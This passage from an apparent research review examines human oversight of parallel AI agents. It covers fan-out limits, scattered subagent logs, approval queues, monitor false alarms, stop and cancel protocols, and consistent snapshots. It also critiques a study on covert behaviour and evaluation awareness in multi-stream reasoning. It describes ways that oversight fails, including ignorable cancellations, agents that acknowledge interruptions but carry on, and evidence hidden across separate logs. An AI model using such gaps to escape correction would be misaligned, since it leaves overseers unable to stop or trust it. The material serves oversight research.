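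Su and colleagues claim that the extra streams express awareness that is absent from both the visible answer and the main thinking stream. The table doesn't support the part about the main stream, because the judge read all eight thinking streams together and compared them only with the answer. The closest test is the comparison with an ordinary chain of thought, where the 8B model clearly improved but the 27B model's hidden awareness went from 78% to 74%, a difference well within the margin of error. A single chain of thought from a capable model apparently reveals this kind of awareness about as well as eight streams do. In UK AISI's tests, for example, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its ordinary reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

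The result on covert behaviour is weaker than it looks. The judge chose among six labels, so Su and colleagues put the accuracy of random guessing at about 17%. But deceptive compliance was the correct label in 23 of the 50 test cases, so a judge that always chose it would score 46%, slightly better than the 44% the actual judge scored with the ten-stream model's reasoning.

The largest gains are in the last row, which covers everyday concerns, such as the danger an extreme diet poses to the heart. This measure rises when a model's reasoning includes more concerns, but also when its answer leaves more of them out. If the danger appears in a model's reasoning for 45 of 50 users and in its answer for 42, the model scores 6%. If the danger appears in the reasoning for 30 users and in the answer for 8, the model scores 44%, though its users are much worse off. The ten-stream models could write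 at most 512 tokens of answer, while the ordinary models had 4,096 for reasoning and answer together, so shorter answers may explain part of the gap.

It is also unclear whether the thinking streams affect what the model does. A stream trained on examples of scepticism may produce sceptical remarks simply because it was trained to write in that style. Editing a remark partway through a run and checking whether the answer changes would help show whether the model uses the remark, both in single chains of thought and in multiple streams.

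### Reasoning spread across separate logs

A multi-stream model at least keeps all its text in one table, while subagents write theirs in separate contexts. If 100 subagents each write 10,000 tokens and send back a 500-token report, the orchestrator's log contains only 50,000 of the million tokens they wrote. Long chains of dependent steps still have to go through text, either in an agent's chain of thought or in a message, but the steps can be scattered across many logs.

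Someone who reads every log may still miss a problem if they read the logs one at a time. In the conflict that Lyu and colleagues describe, one agent repaired a group of servers while another copied a faulty service before the repair reached it. Read separately, each log would show an agent doing its job properly. The mistake is visible only in the order of events across the two logs. A multi-stream model records that order automatically, because each row contains what every stream was doing during the same pass. With separate agents, reconstructing the order requires accurate timestamps and a record of which version of each file or service each agent read.

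*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes deployments by who governs the agents. One organisation may govern all of them, several may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. This also affects how much of the agents' reasoning can be read. A company that runs every agent can merge the logs into one timeline and have a monitor read it, but a company whose agent negotiates with a supplier's agent would normally have only its own side of the deliberation. Reid and colleagues also warn that messages between agents could drift until people can't understand them.

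Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) make a similar point about approvals in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. They argue that when one agent's work triggers another's, no single view shows the whole sequence of actions. A person may approve the first agent's stated aim without seeing that a second agent will make a payment. The researchers compiled their list of threats by having generative AI look for weaknesses in descriptions of agent systems, and an expert reviewed the results. Like the warnings from Reid and colleagues, their list is an argument about what could go wrong and doesn't measure how often scattered logs actually hide something.

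Separate logs can also have advantages. A subagent with one narrow job may write a log short enough to read in full, and anything unrelated to the job stands out. An overseer can also compare logs. If one agent's log records that it warned another agent about a faulty server, the warning should appear in the other agent's log too.

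## Human supervision of many parallel agents

The person reading those logs has a serial bottleneck, even if the agents don't. Someone supervising ten agents can carefully judge only one agent's work at a time, while the other nine wait or carry on unwatched. Researchers ran into the same problem years ago when they asked how many robots or drones one person could control.

### The fan-out formula

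Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can manage the fan-out. It depends on how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level (N) and how long the person spends on it each time they step in (I):

fan-out = N/I + 1

Suppose an AI agent can work alone for 20 minutes and each review takes 4 minutes. While one agent works, the person can review five others, so their fan-out, the number of agents they can manage, is six. If they also need 2 minutes to recall what each agent was doing, each review takes 6 minutes and the fan-out falls to 20/6 + 1, or about four. Olsen and Goodrich think this recall is "probably the largest contributor" to the limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. They also expect each intervention to take longer as the number of robots grows, because the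 person has more to remember and more robots to choose from. A fan-out estimated by timing one or two agents will therefore probably be too high for a person supervising ten.

The time an agent can safely work alone is hard to measure. A robot driving quickly into a dead end seems to be making good progress until it has to turn round. The physicists' agents similarly built many results on an assumption that was too narrow. An overseer who judges by visible progress will leave such agents alone for too long.

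The formula also leaves out waiting. Two agents may need help at once, or the person may not notice that an agent needs help at all. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time an agent waits for attention, W:

fan-out = N/(I + W) + 1

If the agents in the example wait 4 minutes for each review, the fan-out drops from about four to three.

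Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits with twelve people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission and had to change the plan when something unexpected happened. On average, a drone waited 82 seconds while the person solved its problem, 35 seconds while the person was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the person hadn't noticed the problem. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of the waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, so the queue was a small part of the delay.

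In the harder session, including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person could manage, by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the computer helped. The drop was 36% even when the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version recommended ways to avoid busy periods, and people became so absorbed in rearranging the schedule that they neglected their drones. Only three people used each version. Everyone had four drones, so the experiment did not directly test the predicted fan-outs.

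### People supervising coding agents

Developers who run coding agents in parallel also tend to use only a few. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 such developers at their own research organisation, and eight usually ran three sessions at once. Each developer's maximum was between three and eight sessions, except for one who could hand small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud.

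The researchers then built a planning tool and a dashboard, and 16 people did short coding tasks with and without them. With the tools, people completed 63% more tasks per minute and ran an average of 3.25 agents at their peak, up from 2.31. On a seven-point scale, they rated their ability to notice agents that had finished or needed help at 6.19, up from 3.63. But their rating of how well they could redirect an agent hardly changed (3.94 to 4.13), and their sense of control didn't improve significantly. One participant felt less inclined to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work deeply. A dashboard can evidently help with the unnoticed problems that Cummings and Mitchell found, but the overseer still has to judge the work. The researchers checked the finished code only lightly, so some of the extra output may have been faulty.

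Judging an agent's work is hard even when a person supervises only one. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes made a hidden mistake that the standard checks didn't catch, such as ignoring refunds when it added up a bill. People fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

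People who recognised the mistake spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes, one person can manage about four agents when each review takes 5.8 minutes, but fewer than three when it takes 10.8 minutes. A person who checks carelessly can therefore seem to have a higher fan-out, although the comparison is rough because the times cover the whole task.

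An agent's success also seems to make people less careful. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

A human supervisor cannot realistically read everything the agents write. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents write 34 to 47 tokens per second, while an average adult reads about five. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, some of whom treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. The developers also set limits for an agent in advance and planned the work with it, which can prevent some mistakes they would otherwise have to find later.

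Isarta's *Brain Fry* describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 American workers, in which people with one AI tool rated their own productivity at 3.3 out of 5, people with three rated it at 4.1, and people with four or more rated it at 3.7. People whose work required a lot of AI oversight also reported 12% more mental fatigue (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘AI brain fry’ is real*). This is weak evidence about parallel agents, since a tool is not an agent and people who use four or more tools may have different jobs from those who use fewer.

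Practitioners offer similar advice, though it is opinion based on their own work. Osmani recommends running only as many agents as a person can properly review, which for most people is a low single-digit number, and reviewing several agents' work in one sitting to switch less often. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *New trend*, can review only one significant change at a time but keeps finding smaller tasks for other agents to do meanwhile.

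### Stopping and correcting many threads

An overseer who spots a problem needs a way to stop or redirect the agents. To stop fifty delivery vans safely, the order has to reach every van, vans on a motorway have to leave it before they park, and somebody has to account for the parcels on board. Stopping a many-threaded agent similarly requires getting the message to every thread, dealing with actions already under way, and leaving half-finished work in a safe state.

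Current software doesn't make it easy to stop all the agents at once. *Airlock* (2026) compares several systems, including A2A, a protocol that agents use to give each other tasks. A2A has no command to cancel everything, so the operator has to list the tasks and cancel them one by one, while agents could be starting new ones. Under MCP, a protocol that connects models to tools, the receiver of a cancellation may ignore it. Most ways of stopping work depend on the receiver's cooperation, and only killing a process forces the work to end.

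The software around a model can close some of the gaps in human supervision. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) proposes that once the software accepts a stop, no tool or model request may start, all helpers must stop, and the software must withdraw any open requests for approval. Otherwise, someone could press Stop and later trigger an action by approving an old request. Checking for a stop before every tool starts is safer than checking once per step, because a tool could start between the per-step checks.

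Actions already under way are harder to handle. Nobody can recall a sent email, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks may fail when an agent's actions are irreversible. Knowing which actions are unresolved helps, so the software in *Agentao* (2026) logs the end of every action that started, whether it finished, failed or stopped early.

Stopping only one thread can also cause trouble. In the system that *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes, cancelling a subtask lets the subtasks waiting for it go ahead, unless the orchestrator changes the plan. If one thread was checking a contract and another was waiting to sign it, cancelling the check could let the second thread sign. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which generates safety tests for agents, has a stricter standard for interruptions. An agent fails the test if it acknowledges the interruption but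 carries on. To pass, it has to hold or cancel queued operations, save its progress, report that it has paused, and wait for explicit permission to resume.

To correct a running task, a system has to keep outdated work from taking effect while new work begins. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each version of a task its own permission to publish results. When the user changes the task, the system revokes the old version's permission before shutting down its remaining work. A slow thread may run a little longer, but it can't publish an outdated result.

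The agent still has to act on the correction. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on long web tasks and found that even capable agents often kept relying on outdated assumptions after the user changed the request. With many threads, one that was still relying on outdated assumptions could undo the others' corrected work.

### Logs that show a state that never existed

An overseer needs to know the state of several threads before correcting them, but reading their logs one after another can be misleading. Suppose thread A has $100 to spend, thread B has nothing, and A sends B $60. An overseer who reads A's log before the transfer and B's log after it will think the threads have $160 in total. If the overseer instead reads B's log before the money arrives and A's log after it has left, the total will appear to be $40.

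| What the overseer reads | Thread A | Thread B | In transit | Apparent total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A before the transfer, B after it | $100 | $60 | Not recorded | $160 |
| B before the money arrives, A after it has left | $40 | $0 | Not recorded | $40 |
| A consistent snapshot | $40 | $0 | $60 | $100 |

*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) describes how to take a consistent snapshot without a shared clock and without stopping the work. The method requires messages between two threads to arrive in the order they were sent. A thread records its own state and then sends a marker to each thread it can message, before sending anything else. A thread that receives a marker does the same, unless it has already recorded its state. If a message arrives after a thread has recorded its state but before the sender's marker, the thread records that message as in transit.

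In the example, suppose A has sent the $60 but it hasn't arrived. B starts the snapshot by recording $0 and sending A a marker. When the marker arrives, A records $40 and sends a marker back. B receives the $60 before A's marker, so it records $60 in transit, and the total is $100. If A had recorded its state before sending the money, it would have recorded $100. Its marker would then have reached B before the money, so B would not have counted the $60.

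A consistent snapshot may show a state that never existed at a single instant, but the system could always have reached that state from its starting point and gone from there to where it ended up, as a summary of Chandy and Lamport explains. This makes the snapshot reliable for finding problems that persist, such as two agents each waiting for the other, but it can miss a conflict that came and went. AI agents also affect each other through shared files and servers, which send no markers of their own, so engineers would have to make each shared store take part in the snapshot as if it were another thread.

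### What the safeguards cost

If a person has to approve payments, deletions and other irreversible actions, they can stop a mistake before it does harm, but the requests form a queue. If each agent needs six approvals an hour and each one takes a minute, ten agents will use up the person's whole hour. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, a level that seven of these agents would reach. Approvals are also demanding. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to judge an action's accuracy, safety and possible consequences while trying to get their own work done. Approval therefore suits a small number of important actions.

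If a reviewer checks the work when the agents' results are combined, the agents can run without interruption until then, and the reviewer can see whether the results contradict each other. This works well in the kind of system Lyu and colleagues describe, where each agent has its own copy of the shared state and the copies are merged at the end, because changes to a copy affect nothing else before the merge. But the later a reviewer finds a mistake, the more work the agents may have to redo. The review can also become a bottleneck, as Cursor's integrator did.

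Automated monitors can watch every thread and flag the ones that one person should look at. Olsen and Goodrich compare this to showing a security guard the cameras that have detected the most movement, which fails when a windstorm fills the screens with waving trees. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 actions an hour, catches the one that is harmful, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The person gets about eleven alarms, ten of them false. At 4 minutes each, checking them takes 44 minutes. The person may still ignore the real one. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 56% accepted malicious code despite a monitor's warning. A monitor that pauses the thread until someone responds would be safer, but every false alarm would hold up work.

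Limiting the number of threads gives the overseer more time for each, but the work takes longer. Osmani suggests slowing the agents to match the person's review rate, so that unreviewed work doesn't pile up. But extra time helps only if people use it well. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, each person had just one agent, yet in 23 of the 71 cases they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example they were given or asking the agent to check its own code.
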